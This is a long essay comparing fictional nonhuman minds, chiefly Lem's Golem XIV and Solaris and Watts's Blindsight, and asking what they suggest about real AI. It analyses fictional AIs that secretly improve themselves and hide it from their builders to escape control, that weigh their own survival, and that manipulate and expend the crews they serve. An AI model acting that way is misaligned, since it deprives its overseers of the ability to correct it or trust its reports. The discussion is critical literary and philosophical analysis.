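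Lem's portrait of Golem works very well as a character study but not as a forecast. Golem would risk destruction to learn what lies outside the universe, and this shows its priorities more clearly than all of Creve's remarks on its manners.

### Does Golem want power?

Creve says that Golem has no interest in questions of power, and that this is why humanity is in no danger from such machines. He makes this important claim only in parentheses, and the second introduction casts doubt on it a few pages later.

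According to this writer, the builders knew that they could not assemble, piece by piece, a mind greater than their own, so they made an embryo and brought it to a threshold beyond which it could improve itself, much as a nuclear reaction keeps itself going once there is enough uranium. They didn't know how far the process had gone. Golem gradually became its own builder and hid this from them until they could no longer control it.

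The writer is unsympathetic to Golem, but he quotes its testimony to Congress. Golem admitted that it had told no one, and compared itself to Daedalus, who had not informed King Minos about "certain properties of feather and wax". In the Greek myth, Minos holds the craftsman Daedalus captive on Crete, and Daedalus makes wings and flies away, so Golem is joking that it is an escaped prisoner. Creve doesn't dispute the facts, but he thinks that wanting to make Golem a slave of the Pentagon was far worse than the trick Golem used to avoid it. He may well be right, but Golem is still just as able to deceive the people in charge of it.

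Golem can want control over its own construction without caring about ruling people. It didn't tell its builders what it was doing because they could have stopped it. Colossus has to govern people to keep the peace, whereas Golem wants to understand existence and mostly needs people to leave it alone. Neither machine acts out of hatred, and they treat humanity differently largely because their goals differ.

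In the second lecture, Golem explains its restraint to an imaginary child who asks why it doesn't rush to help mankind. If it filled the solar system with particles that swallowed every nuclear explosion, people would go back to older weapons. If it got rid of those too, someone could still design particles that damage a nation's genes, so that the country collapses three or four generations later without knowing anybody had attacked it. To prevent that, Golem would have to abolish genetic engineering, along with the cures it might bring. In the end it would have to close every laboratory and patrol every basement. Golem concludes that people can be saved only if they themselves change.

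Golem's decision not to intervene rests on a calculation about what would work. It says it refused to plan America's wars because the strategy was futile, not because it hated evil. Colossus considers the same quarrelsome species and calculates that ruling it is worth the trouble. Creve treats Golem's lack of interest in power as part of its nature, but on Golem's own account, its decision not to intervene depends on a judgement that could change with circumstances.

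Golem's attitude to its own survival is also less clear than it claims. In the first lecture it promises that if people attack the spirit in the machine, "it will not even defend itself". This fits its calm when the Pentagon threatened to dismantle it, but fits less well with the secrecy and the emergency routine. A mind that wants to keep learning would also seem to have a reason to keep existing.

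### The preacher's mask

Golem has no emotions, yet it is remarkably rude and sounds a good deal like a brilliant, impatient old man. During its first months at MIT, it used leading questions to humiliate famous scholars in public, a habit it later dropped for unknown reasons. When an audience member interrupts its second lecture, it replies, "Don't interrupt the preacher." It tells the philosophers that their wish to learn what they cannot know makes it feel like laughing.

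Lem would probably have admitted to some resemblance to Golem. In *Lem at Amazon*, he says that Golem's views are generally his own, expressed with more emphasis and pathos, and compares the book to a "magnifying projector". He calls himself a misanthrope, though a milder one than Golem. He disagrees with Golem's claim that human emotions and the morality of the Gospels are redundant, and he thinks nobody could seriously propose that humans stop being human.

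The main theory of the first lecture is also Lem's own. Golem argues that living things exist to pass on the genetic code, which makes them something like disposable packaging, and that the brain began as the code's overseer in the body. Lem points out that he published this idea three years before Richard Dawkins called it the selfishness of genes. *Votum separatum*, on Lem's official website, repeats the claim and treats *Golem XIV* as the culmination of his philosophy. Golem is more modest and tells its listeners that molecular biologists are already saying part of the theory.

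Any opinions a human author gives Golem will be intelligible to humans, so that is no objection to the character. Golem's scorn is more of a problem, because people show contempt to defend their standing or when they are annoyed, and Golem supposedly has no standing to defend and cannot be annoyed.

Lem answers through Golem, which tells the philosophers that it chose its grand, prophetic style because that style reaches a mixed audience, and that it speaks more technically to specialists. It says it doesn't feel the emotions it displays, and it openly uses human language like "a mask with a polite painted smile". On this account, Golem's scorn is a teaching method, and is no better evidence about its mind than Rorschach's swearing is about Rorschach's.

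The answer is clever, but if it attributes every humanlike remark to the mask and every strange one to the mind, nothing Golem says could count against the portrait. A fairer test is how Golem behaves when it has less need for the mask. Popp describes late-night conversations in which Golem spoke off the record to him and Creve. It dropped the elaborate style, as we would expect if that style was a mask for the public. But it was still "caustic, terse, mischievous", and by then it no longer cared whether they could keep up. Since the mischief wasn't meant to help them understand, it looks like part of Golem itself.

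Lem can be defended even here, because Popp is a poor witness. He admits that he and Creve were very young and thought of themselves as the elect, and that when Golem called people crippled by individuality, they assumed it meant other people. He might easily have mistaken Golem's indifference for teasing.

### What a reader can predict

The Marginal Revolution blog post *How did Stanislaw Lem imagine advanced computer intelligence?* (2026) recommends the Golem section as a picture of how an artificial general intelligence is likely to behave. It quotes the passage in which Creve calls Golem unpredictable, sometimes courteous and sometimes unreachable. This is a curious choice, because readers can't tell from the passage how such a system would behave, only that it would surprise them.

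The lectures are more helpful. A reader who knows that Golem wants to understand existence, and that its builders wanted a general, can predict that it will refuse the job. The reader can also predict that Golem will probably hide any changes to itself that the builders would have stopped, and that it will stay at MIT only as long as staying interferes little with its aim. Golem tells its audience that it is leaving the human world and what it hopes to find. A summary on Lem.pl calls this departure inexplicable, which may be true of its timing and method but not of its motive. A reader still cannot predict which guests Golem will refuse to hear or when it will make a joke, just as onlookers could not predict Deep Blue's next move.

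Lem never shows what Golem would do if it needed something that people also needed, which is the prediction that matters most. Minds always leave the Earth before they grow large enough to boil its oceans and melt its continents. Golem calls this departure inevitable, but doesn't say whether such a mind leaves to spare the inhabitants or merely because the planet is too small. If it leaves only because the planet is too small, humanity's safety depends on the mind having somewhere better to go.

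Annie's motives are even harder to work out than Golem's. Golem tells its audience that she could release nuclear energy on a large scale from a great distance. When it imagines them asking why she doesn't, it replies that it is not her press secretary. Her silence makes her a more convincing alien than Golem but a less useful one, because no reader could say what she would or wouldn't do.

Golem is a better guide to real AI systems than its Cold War setting suggests. It jokes that it descends from Turing's machine, the mathematical model of a computer, on its father's side and from a library on its mother's. Language models have similar origins, and like Golem they can take on many personas. But the library matters more to them than Lem supposes. Golem's argument depends on the self having come first in animals, with intelligence added later to serve it. A language model acquires much of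 its ability and its stock of human characters together, from the same text. Lem gives a good reason not to assume that an AI must have an animal's motives, but no reason to think that it will lose the motives it has learned from people, unless minds really do outgrow their education as they become more intelligent. In Golem's world, they outgrow at least the military part of that education. Honest Annie was also taught ethics for nine months, and nobody at MIT can tell whether any of that teaching lasted.

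## What does Watts's Blindsight say about intelligence without consciousness?

Golem says it has no personality, but Lem leaves open whether it has experiences. In *Blindsight*, Watts describes aliens that outthink the human characters, most of whom come to believe that the aliens experience nothing. The aliens' aims are fairly ordinary for living creatures, and their lack of consciousness doesn't explain those aims, so the novel gives little reason to think that a mind without consciousness must want strange and terrible things.

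The title refers to a real neurological condition. Damage to the visual areas at the back of the brain can leave people blind in all or part of their field of view, even though their eyes work. Some of them can still point to a light they say they can't see, and when an experimenter insists that they guess, they are right much more often than chance would predict. Susan James, the linguist in the novel, imagines someone whose brain detects an approaching bus without their being aware of seeing it. They just have a strong feeling that they should move, and five seconds later the bus drives over the spot where they were standing.

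People with healthy brains do something similar on a small scale. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel mentions in *AI and Consciousness* that some visual illusions make people say that one of two objects of equal size is smaller, yet they open their fingers to the same width when reaching for either. Watts asks whether a creature could do everything without consciousness, including travel between the stars.

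### The voice from Rorschach

*Blindsight* is set in the late twenty-first century. After alien probes burn up over Earth, a ship called *Theseus* carries a small crew far beyond the planets. There they find Rorschach, a dark tangle of spikes the size of a city, growing in orbit around a failed star. The narrator, Siri Keeton, had half his brain removed in childhood to treat his epilepsy. His job is to read specialists' outward behaviour and report on their work to Earth without understanding the work himself. Another crew member, James, has divided her brain among several personalities, who take turns to speak. The commander, Jukka Sarasti, is a vampire, from an extinct predatory species that geneticists have revived. He speaks for the Captain, the ship's AI.

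Rorschach talks to the crew in fluent English. James's personalities chat with it for hours, but it keeps answering questions with questions, so they grow suspicious and start to set traps. One of them, Sascha, tells it that "our cousins lie about the family tree", which could mean that they tell lies or that they lounge around. A listener who noticed the ambiguity would have asked what she meant. Rorschach says only that it would like to know about this tree, a reply that would suit almost any remark that mentioned a tree. When Sascha calls her nephews "hard as Hobblinites", a word she has made up, Rorschach observes that she hasn't mentioned her father. Finally she insults it obscenely, but it is as friendly as ever the next time it calls.

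James concludes that Rorschach has worked out the rules of human conversation by observing it, but doesn't understand what either side is saying. Isaac Szpindel, the biologist, recognises this as a Chinese Room, after a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagines himself locked in a room while people push sheets of Chinese characters through a slot. He can't read Chinese, but he uses an enormous rulebook to work out which characters to send back. If the rules were good enough, the people outside would think they were talking to someone fluent. Searle argues that neither he nor the room as a whole understands any Chinese, and that a computer running a program doesn't understand the symbols it handles either, because it only follows rules for manipulating them. He later extended the argument from understanding to consciousness.

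Siri, who calls himself a Chinese Room, thinks Searle's argument is a fallacy. He says the man is only one component and the whole system understands Chinese, just as a brain can understand English though no single neuron does. Schwitzgebel doesn't go that far, but he thinks Searle relies too heavily on the intuition that nothing in the room understands. Our intuitions about ordinary men and books may be worthless at the scale the room would require. To match the best language models, the man would have to work for tens of thousands of lifetimes without a mistake. A book that listed a reply to every possible five minutes of Chinese would need far more pages than the observable universe has atoms.

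James has better evidence than Searle, because she tests Rorschach and it fails. But a wary stranger might also dodge her questions and ignore her insults. When the crew send a probe towards it, Rorschach sneers, "You think we're nothing but a Chinese Room," and tells James that it will take her first. Szpindel points out afterwards that hers was the only name it knew. On a later expedition inside Rorschach, however, a wall closes and cuts James off from the others, and near the end of the novel a new personality in her head seizes the ship's controls. Siri suspects that Rorschach planted it. If he is right, the threat was connected to a plan, which is a good part of what it takes to mean something by one's words.

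### Two prisoners

The crew eventually capture two scramblers, their name for the many-armed creatures that live inside Rorschach. Robert Cunningham, who replaces Szpindel as biologist, finds that they have no genes and nothing he would call a brain. He thinks Rorschach's magnetic fields run much of their chemistry, so he compares the scramblers to honeycomb and Rorschach to the bees.

James tests the intelligence of the two prisoners by separating them and torturing them with microwaves. One sees a shape, and the other can stop the pain by picking that shape from a menu, so they have to communicate to make it stop. Within minutes they progress from yellow squares to moving four-dimensional solids that differ by one facet in a single frame. When she turns to arithmetic, they soon predict ten-digit prime numbers. James knows exactly what information they are exchanging but can't work out how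 they encode it.

Cunningham isn't impressed at first, since computer programs do this sort of thing "without ever waking up". He becomes frightened when he works out how an earlier scrambler hid from the crew in plain sight. Human eyes move in quick jumps, and the brain ignores whatever happens during them. The scrambler had detected the firing of the crew's nerves from across the room and moved only during the jumps. It could hardly have inherited this trick, because its ancestors had never met a human eye, so it must have improvised. (Cunningham also thinks the trick was rather stupid. It fails as soon as several people are watching, because their eyes don't jump in step.)

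James then shows one of the prisoners a pyramid, a star, a scrambler and Rorschach, and asks it to name what is there. It names everything except the scrambler. Siri later decides that the creature had correctly answered a different question, by listing what it was aware of, which did not include itself. This helps to persuade him that the scramblers are unconscious. The omission doesn't support that conclusion, because a creature that was aware of nothing would have had no reason to list the other three either. It suggests at most that scramblers have no concept of themselves, and even that is doubtful, because the prisoner gets the answer right after another dose of microwaves.

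A mind might lack a self and still have experiences. In *Being No One* (2003), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that there are no selves, only systems that model themselves and don't recognise the model as a model. He doesn't deny that people feel pain, although Siri, after reading up on theories of consciousness, says Metzinger "wouldn't even admit it existed". Schwitzgebel lists a sense of oneself as the subject of one's experiences among ten features that might be essential to consciousness, and he thinks nobody knows which of the ten are. For all the crew can tell, the scramblers could have no selves and still be in agony. James seems to fear this, and she refuses the drugs that would have taken away her guilt.

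### Why small talk looks like an attack

Sascha asks Siri to imagine that he is a scrambler receiving a human broadcast for the first time. The signal is too orderly to have arisen by chance, so something intelligent must have sent it. In a scrambler's experience, signals from relatives and allies are useful, and signals from enemies may at least contain tactical information. This signal is full of remarks like "I really enjoyed him", which a creature without feelings or a self can't use, so the time and effort spent decoding it are wasted. Relatives and allies don't send such things, so the scrambler classes the signal as a virus and its sender as an attacker. On this theory, humanity started the war by broadcasting its conversations into space, and the scramblers would treat an apology as another attack.

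This is a brilliant idea, and probably the most alien one in the book, but it is hard to reconcile with how clever the scramblers are elsewhere. A species that can work out human eyesight on the spot should also be able to work out that people usually broadcast to one another. Remarks about feelings also contain useful information. Someone who says she enjoyed a restaurant will probably go back, and a hunter could use that without knowing what enjoyment is like. Siri believes that Rorschach predicted the crew's behaviour far in advance and manipulated James from the inside, which would be difficult for anything that threw away everything people say about themselves.

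James holds out against the theory longer than her other personalities do. She has a personal reason to, since she believes communication can resolve any conflict, and if the theory is true, communication caused this one.

### Sarasti's case against consciousness

Sarasti makes the novel's main argument that consciousness is wasteful while violently assaulting Siri, who he thinks would explain away anything gentler. He argues that sleepwalkers can drive and hold conversations, and that your body begins to move a finger before you are aware of deciding to move it. Scientists get their best ideas when they stop thinking about the problem, and pianists ruin a performance by paying attention to their fingers. People learn such skills consciously, but software also learns from experience, and Sarasti sees no sign that it needs to feel anything.

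He also thinks consciousness is a burden because modelling yourself takes energy and time, which matters when a lion is jumping at you. In his account, brains that had evolved to model the world began to model their own modelling, and the habit spread like parasitic DNA, which copies itself through a genome without helping the organism. James objects that natural selection would have removed anything so harmful. Sarasti replies that a design only has to beat the alternatives around it to survive. In his view, humans have done well because they haven't yet met a real competitor, like flightless birds on a remote island.

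This is a fair reply to James, but it shows only that a useless consciousness could have survived. Sarasti's examples don't show that consciousness is useless. The pianist who doesn't watch her fingers is still listening to the music, and moving a finger is a poor model for deciding to take up the piano. The condition of blindsight is also a problem for his argument. People with the condition see much less well than sighted people, and they seldom act on what they have detected until somebody makes them guess. James notices the same thing in the scramblers, which seem not to "know they know, unless you hurt them". If unconscious perception is like that, consciousness appears to be useful, at least in brains like ours.

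Scientists disagree about what that might be. According to Global Workspace Theory, which Schwitzgebel considers probably the leading scientific theory, a perception or thought is conscious when it is available to many specialised processes at once. Someone who consciously feels a pain, for example, can describe it, remember it and plan around it. If this theory is right, Watts's premise is harder to accept, because sharing information this widely is very useful. A scrambler seems to do so when it combines what it has detected about human nerves with control of its own limbs and invents a new way of hiding, so it may well be conscious.

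Higher Order theories suit Watts better. They hold, roughly, that a mental state is conscious only if the mind represents itself as being in that state, and the scramblers, as Sascha describes them, have no circuitry that monitors the rest of their circuitry. Integrated Information Theory, a rival, ties consciousness to the way a system's parts affect one another, so its supporters would want to examine the scramblers' wiring before concluding from their intelligence whether they are conscious. The scramblers are therefore possible on some respectable theories and doubtful on others. In *Best SFF Novels of the Decade* (2011), a Tor.com critic seems about right in calling *Blindsight* the best hard science fiction novel of its decade while remaining unconvinced of all the ramifications of its central argument.

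Even if consciousness is useless, people might reasonably want to keep it. According to *Peter Watts and Consciousness*, Watts later suggested to readers on Reddit that perhaps we should identify with the parasite, consciousness, rather than with its host. In the novel, Amanda Bates, the crew's soldier, asks, "What's the difference between being dead, and just not knowing you're alive?" when she considers whether humans could compete by engineering their consciousness away.

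### What the scramblers want

Watts connects the claim that the scramblers feel nothing to the claim that they are hostile only through the theory about broadcasts, though readers can easily confuse the two. For much of the novel the crew find Rorschach's purposes obscure, and one of James's personalities can't see why it would be hostile at all, since humans have nothing it needs. Bates's answer is the simplest: the crew have come to break in, and Rorschach may be defending itself.

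Most of what Rorschach and the scramblers do makes sense on that assumption. Rorschach warns the ship to keep away, grows, and repairs its wounds. The two prisoners are spies, and when they break out, a dead scrambler takes the place of one of them so that prisoner can stay behind and seize Cunningham. The crew's guns shoot the decoys to pieces, and other scramblers catch some of the fragments, apparently to recover what the prisoners had learned. Rorschach then cripples *Theseus* without destroying it, and Sarasti thinks it wants to study the crew. These creatures protect themselves and their kin, and try to learn about a rival before it learns about them. A biologist would expect much of this from any social animal that had to compete to survive.

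Cunningham explains why feeling matters so little here. As long as you pull your hand out of a flame, he says, it makes no difference to natural selection whether you did it because it hurt or because of some feedback rule. The same goes for fighting off intruders. Even if the scramblers were conscious, they could do almost everything they do in the novel for the same purposes, just as a conscious Deep Blue could still have played to win.

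The scramblers' lack of feeling might still matter in one way, by making them incapable of pity. Cunningham guesses that an automaton would lack empathy, because something that can't feel can't really relate to something that does. But consciousness doesn't guarantee pity, since AM is conscious and tortures its prisoners, and an unconscious system could have the goal of keeping people from harm. The scramblers' evolution among competitors is a better guide to what they will do next than their lack of consciousness.

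### Are chatbots like scramblers?

*BLINDSIGHT by Peter Watts*, a post on the blog Classics of Science Fiction, compares the novel with the present, in which billions of people talk with chatbots that have no conscious self-awareness, then adds, "At least we hope they don't." That caution is wise because, as Schwitzgebel argues, experts don't know whether AI systems are conscious or soon will be. He also argues that companies will have built thousands or millions of systems whose consciousness is disputed before anyone finds out.

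Part of his evidence is that experts disagree widely. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2023 for about a 25% chance of conscious AI within a decade, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that AI systems were already conscious. Others, including the neuroscientist Anil Seth, think conscious AI is a distant prospect if it is possible at all. This disagreement doesn't prove that nobody is right, but it makes it unlikely that either side has overlooked a simple, decisive argument. Watts jokes about the problem by imagining a future in which AIs say they have worked out what consciousness is but can't explain it to us.

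Rorschach and chatbots do have something important in common, which Schwitzgebel's Mimicry Argument describes. Viceroy butterflies have evolved to look like monarchs, which predators avoid because they are toxic, so you can't infer from a viceroy's wings that it is toxic, though it may be. Similarly, fluent speech is normally good evidence of a conscious speaker, but much weaker evidence when the speaker has learned to produce humanlike speech for human listeners. Rorschach fits this description very well, and Schwitzgebel thinks today's language models still mostly fit it, despite their post-training.

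The argument shows only that one kind of evidence is unreliable. James's team go beyond it when they conclude that Rorschach understands nothing, as do people who cite *Blindsight* to prove that chatbots are empty. Siri ends his story by recalling that an unconscious imitator would be good at faking feelings, and admits that he can't really tell us whether he is one.

The comparison fails in other ways. Sascha's traps would not catch a current language model, which would notice that "lying" could mean either telling untruths or lounging around, and would probably ask what a Hobblinite was. The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues imagined an octopus that taps a cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the islanders' messages and impersonates one of them. They expected the impersonation to fail when somebody asked for help with a new physical task, such as building a coconut catapult.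 Rorschach is much like this octopus, but language models have since done surprisingly well at tasks that seemed to require understanding.

Scramblers cannot make sense of human talk about selves and feelings, while language models learned from enormous amounts of it and readily talk about themselves. Language models also have no ancestors that fought off rivals. A language model could be as unconscious as a scrambler and still not share the scramblers' goals, because its own goals would have a different origin.

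### The other machine

*Blindsight* also has a human-built AI, the Captain, though it gets far less attention than Rorschach. Siri later thinks the Captain arranged much of what the crew believed they had done themselves. It heard the scramblers tapping to each other in their cages and turned up the sound so that James would notice and think the discovery was hers. It may have provoked Rorschach into attacking in order to see how it fought. When Sarasti has a seizure, a robot drives a spike into his skull, and the Captain then uses his body to push Siri into a shuttle. The Captain blows up the ship to destroy Rorschach and sends Siri home with the data.

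Watts gives the scramblers' goals a plausible origin, because evolution explains why they defend themselves, though he is much less convincing about why they would mistake conversation for combat. He says little about where the Captain's goals came from. Presumably its makers gave it the mission, but readers never learn what its orders were or how it came to treat the crew as expendable.

Bates predicts the aliens' behavior better than anyone who starts from their lack of feeling. A reader who assumes that Rorschach will defend itself can foresee that it will resist intruders and hide its strength until it needs to use it. The Captain is predictable in a similar way. It will protect the mission before the crew, and it will tell the crew whatever keeps them useful. Its particular moves are harder to predict, and Siri understands most of them only afterwards.

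Watts returned to this problem in *Echopraxia* (2014), which *Blindsight & Echopraxia by Peter Watts* (2018) calls a "sidequel". The hero of *Echopraxia*, a biologist with an unaltered brain, travels with a vampire and with monks of the Bicameral Order, who have linked their brains into a hive mind. He spends much of the book finding out what smarter minds have used him for.

The scramblers are a poor model for real AI, since developers don't produce AI by making it fight for survival. A reader who expects real systems to be territorial like the scramblers would need a separate argument, such as instrumental convergence. The Captain is a better model because people built it for a purpose, it is more capable than they are, and it manages them through Sarasti. Nobody aboard asks whether it is conscious. Siri asks it whether Sarasti ever made a decision of his own, and the Captain replies only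 that the crew were happier that way.

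## Can a human author write a mind that is not human?

Siri works out what the Captain was doing only after the event, but Watts had to plan the moves of something cleverer than any human beforehand, with a human brain. He also had to imagine creatures that feel nothing, which is a separate problem, because a mind can be strange without being clever. Authors have found some ways around the first problem, but these don't help much with the second.

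### Characters smarter than their authors

The American writer Vernor Vinge met the first problem early. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee whose intelligence scientists have amplified. Vinge never wrote the important sequel, about the first amplified human. The wiki page *Vinge law* reproduces his account of trying something similar and sending it to the magazine editor John Campbell, who replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

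Yudkowsky later turned this into a rule that characters can't be significantly smarter than their authors, for the same reason that anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves would have to play chess as well as it did.

Authors can cheat a little to make a character quicker and luckier than themselves, but this doesn't supply ideas that no human could have had. The novelist Larry Niven has observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. The author also chooses the puzzles, can plant the means of solving them several chapters earlier, and can decree that a clever-sounding plan works. Watts's scrambler, which moves only while human eyes are jumping, is an impressive example. It improvises the trick on the spot, but Watts could take as long as he liked and read about eye movements first.

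Vinge advised authors to keep superhumans offstage, or to write about them as children or in disguise. He noted another solution in an episode of the television comedy *Quark*, which made the superman senile. In a 2003 interview with Strange Horizons, he added that an enormous disaster can knock civilisation back to a level an author can describe, or the laws of nature can limit intelligence. In his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), that limit is lower closer to the centre of the galaxy. These are sensible ways to get a novel written, but they all remove or weaken the superintelligence, so a reader who is curious about it has little to examine.

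Vinge's limit applies to a character's plans much more than to its goals. A novelist who couldn't devise a winning military campaign can still write that a machine wants to win the war and succeeds. The details of the campaign will be vague or unconvincing, but the goal may be exactly right.

### Why the monster wants the woman

Writers are more likely to get a nonhuman mind's goals wrong because of how people imagine other minds. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that people predict one another by putting themselves in the other person's place. We can't simulate somebody's neurons one by one, so we use our own brain as a stand-in and see how it reacts. This works well when the other brain is like ours, but when it isn't, we attribute some of our own reactions to it without noticing.

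Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of old pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a beautiful woman. Nothing about a giant insect's evolution would make it desire a human being. They guess that the illustrators never thought about this, and instead imagined looking at the woman, found her attractive, and gave that feeling to the monster. An alien that lusted after a pine tree would have struck the illustrators as absurd.

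Publishers had a simpler reason to put women on covers, since many of their customers were young men. But this doesn't explain why those customers found nothing odd in a monster being attracted to a woman. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, no cover of the time showed a man running off with a scantily clad giant bug, though that attraction would have made just as much biological sense.

This mistake is hard for an author to catch because it doesn't feel like an assumption. Heinlein probably never had to decide that a computer would dislike being alone, because he could arrive at that idea just by imagining himself as the computer.

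Readers, too, may give a machine human feelings, even when the author has carefully left them out. The introduction to *Writing the Mind*, a Stanford University Press book on nineteenth-century American fiction, describes human brains as ready to build a complex model of another mind from very little material, an ability that fiction exploits.

### A human with parts missing

An obvious remedy is to imagine a person without feelings. In the *Star Trek* episode "Charlie X" (1966), the unemotional Mr Spock loses a game of three-dimensional chess to Captain Kirk and complains that Kirk's inspired play is illogical. The scriptwriters evidently thought a mind without passion would find sensible moves but miss brilliant ones.

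Kasparov expected much the same of real computers, and in 1989 he asked his interviewer whether anyone could see a machine writing a novel. So Deep Blue's pawn sacrifice startled him in 1996. The sacrifice damaged his pawn structure and opened up the board, but Deep Blue had no forced way to win the pawn back. A human would have played it on a feeling that the position was promising, whereas Deep Blue, without any such feeling, looked so far ahead that the long-term weaknesses affected its choice.

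Yudkowsky and Soares compare Kasparov's mistake to expecting a robot arm to fail because it has no blood in it. A rising human player who lost all desire to win would play badly, but Deep Blue had another way of doing what that desire does in a human. Kasparov was right, though, that something like intuition helps. The strongest modern chess programs, such as Stockfish, combine search with a neural network that judges a position without looking ahead, and they play worse without the network.

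Kasparov recovered quickly. He lost that first game but won the match, and he thought his biggest advantage was that he could work out the computer's priorities and adjust his play. He avoided giving it any definite target, such as a piece to win or a king to attack, because without one it drifted. He was no longer picturing a human with something missing. He was asking what this particular machine looked for, and for the rest of the match that was enough. (An improved Deep Blue beat him the following year.)

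Novelists could use Kasparov's method only for machines whose workings they understand or have invented in some detail. Writers who want to depict a more alien mind usually hide its workings.

### An ocean that explains nothing

Lem's novel *Solaris* (1961) is the best-known attempt. A living ocean covers the planet Solaris, and scientists have studied it for more than a century without learning what it is doing. In his essay on the book, Lem complains that aliens in science fiction almost always play some game with us, usually war, whose rules we can hope to learn. He wanted to "cut all threads leading to the personification" of the ocean.

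In *Solaris*, Lem portrays a nonhuman mind mostly by describing scientists' attempts to study it. *Revisiting Solaris* (Slawkowska-Rode and Slawkowski-Rode, 2021) collects their failures. The scientists can never get the same reaction to a stimulus twice. The ocean alters the instruments they lower into it, which changes the readings. They have names for the vast shapes it produces, such as mimoids and symmetriads, but no idea what the shapes are for. From high up, a mimoid looks like a city, which Kelvin, the narrator, attributes to people's need to compare it to something familiar.

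Slawkowska-Rode and Slawkowski-Rode find the classification absurd, because it lists about three hundred forms that recur fairly regularly although the ocean rarely repeats itself. This seems a bit harsh, since meteorologists usefully classify clouds even though no two are alike. But the scientists have nothing like the physics that explains clouds.

Then, in what looks like a personal act, the ocean reads the memories of the people on the research station and sends them visitors. Kelvin's visitor is Harey, a woman he loved, who killed herself. She talks and suffers, and slowly realises that she isn't the original. When the scientists send visitors into space, the visitors come back. *Strange consciousness*, from the newsletter Turing Church, suggests that they might be emissaries, sensors, weapons or gifts. The scientists can talk to the visitors but never to the ocean, and Lem leaves open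 the possibility that the ocean isn't thinking at all.

Lem may not have had a purpose in mind for the ocean in *Solaris*. He recalled that when he wrote the scene in which Kelvin meets Snaut, a drunk and terrified colleague, he didn't yet know what Snaut was afraid of, and found out as he kept writing. So readers may be looking for clues to the ocean's purpose that Lem never put there.

The ocean has one goal that a reader can identify. It keeps its planet's orbit around two stars stable, whether or not it thinks about doing so. A reader can predict that the ocean would counteract anything that nudged the planet off course, but no one can predict even that much about the visitors.

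### What concealment costs

A mind can be understandable even when contact with it fails. In *The “alien” alien in Stanislaw Lem’s Solaris and its manifold echoes*, Rieger (2022) points out that the Martians in H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898) never exchange a word with humans, yet people learn from their behaviour roughly what they want, which is to replace their dying planet with ours. To make a mind seem alien, an author has to hide its motives as well as prevent it from conversing with humans.

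One way to write a nonhuman mind is to show only what it leaves behind. In *Roadside Picnic* (1972), by the Russian brothers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, aliens have visited six places on Earth and gone, leaving objects that kill some people and enrich others. People learn to use some of the objects without understanding them. One character suggests that the aliens stopped for a picnic and the objects are their litter, but nobody can test this theory because the aliens are no longer there to observe.

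Arthur C. Clarke reveals more in *Rendezvous with Rama* (1973). A huge alien spaceship crosses the solar system, and human explorers find it full of machinery they can't explain. A robot walks straight past a man trying to show that he is peaceful. The ship turns out to have come only to refuel. Its makers' technology is still baffling, but a reader now knows why the ship came and why it ignored everybody, and would expect it to ignore people again.

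An author can also keep the alien silent and inactive. In Iain M. Banks's *Excession* (1996), a perfect black sphere appears beside a star that seems to be fifty times older than the universe. One of the Culture's machines remarks that the sphere has done nothing and that all the trouble has come from everybody's reactions to it. Silence preserves the mystery with almost no effort from the author, but the story then has to be about the onlookers, as Banks's mostly is. Rieger thinks the sphere may be the closest of Solaris's descendants to the original. In a short epilogue, though, the sphere finally speaks and loses much of its strangeness. Lem is stricter with Honest Annie, who never speaks again.

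Other authors use a go-between. Readers learn about Rorschach through Siri, and if his account is wrong, they can't easily tell whether Rorschach misled the specialists or Siri misunderstood them. Harey is even less helpful as a go-between because she doesn't know why the ocean made her.

Golem tells its listeners that the personality it shows them is a mask, which lets Lem have an alien mind speak for itself. He gets two brilliant lectures out of this, but readers never know which of Golem's remarks to count as evidence about Golem.

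### Davidson's argument

All these techniques assume that a mind could have purposes of its own and still be impossible for us to understand. The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave a reason to doubt this. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) argues against the popular idea that people or cultures might have concepts so different that no translation between them is possible.

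He begins with an everyday case. You and a friend are watching a ketch, a two-masted sailing boat, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." A yawl is a similar boat with the smaller mast further back. Your friend may have misjudged where the mast is, or may use the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If your friend's eyesight is good and the view is clear, the second explanation is more likely. You work out what your friend means by the word by assuming that your friend is right about the boat.

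You would have to do this for everything said by a stranger whose language you didn't know. You can't tell what the stranger's words mean without knowing what they believe, and you can't discover their detailed beliefs without understanding the words. You can only start by assuming that the stranger mostly believes what you would believe in the same circumstances, and looking for a translation that makes most of what they say true. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. Davidson says that charity "is forced on us", because without it we have nothing to interpret. He concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that somebody's beliefs or concepts were radically different from our own.

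Davidson's lecture is mostly about language and belief, but a similar problem arises with goals. Suppose a creature pushes rocks into a lake every morning. It may want to raise the water level, but it may also want to build a raft and believe that rocks float, or want to stay dry and believe that the lake is a roof. If we can credit it with any beliefs we like, any goal will fit. To choose between goals, we have to assume that the creature is mostly right about rocks and water, and that it acts in ways that suit its goals. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* attributes to Davidson the view that ascribing beliefs correctly requires attention to norms of coherence and rationality. If a creature broke these norms all the time, we would have no reason to ascribe one goal to it over another.

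On this argument, if the ocean never responds in a way that Lem's scientists can find reasonable, their problem is worse than failing to understand a mind, because they have no more grounds for calling the ocean a mind than for calling the weather one.

### Three replies

A natural objection is that Davidson has shown only what we can judge, and that a mind might exist without our being able to recognise it. Davidson considers a version of this in which we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian ourselves. It seems, then, that a language could be wholly closed to us. Davidson replies that we would have only the Saturnian's word that it was translating anything, and we might start to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian correctly.

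Golem is in the Saturnian's position when it tells its audience about Honest Annie. But Davidson's answer isn't fully convincing here. If we had talked with Saturnians for years, and our translations had served us well in trade, engineering and jokes, we wouldn't discard those translations because of one surprising claim about Pluto. We could reasonably believe the Saturnians that a Plutonian mind existed, though we could say what it wanted only as far as they could tell us.

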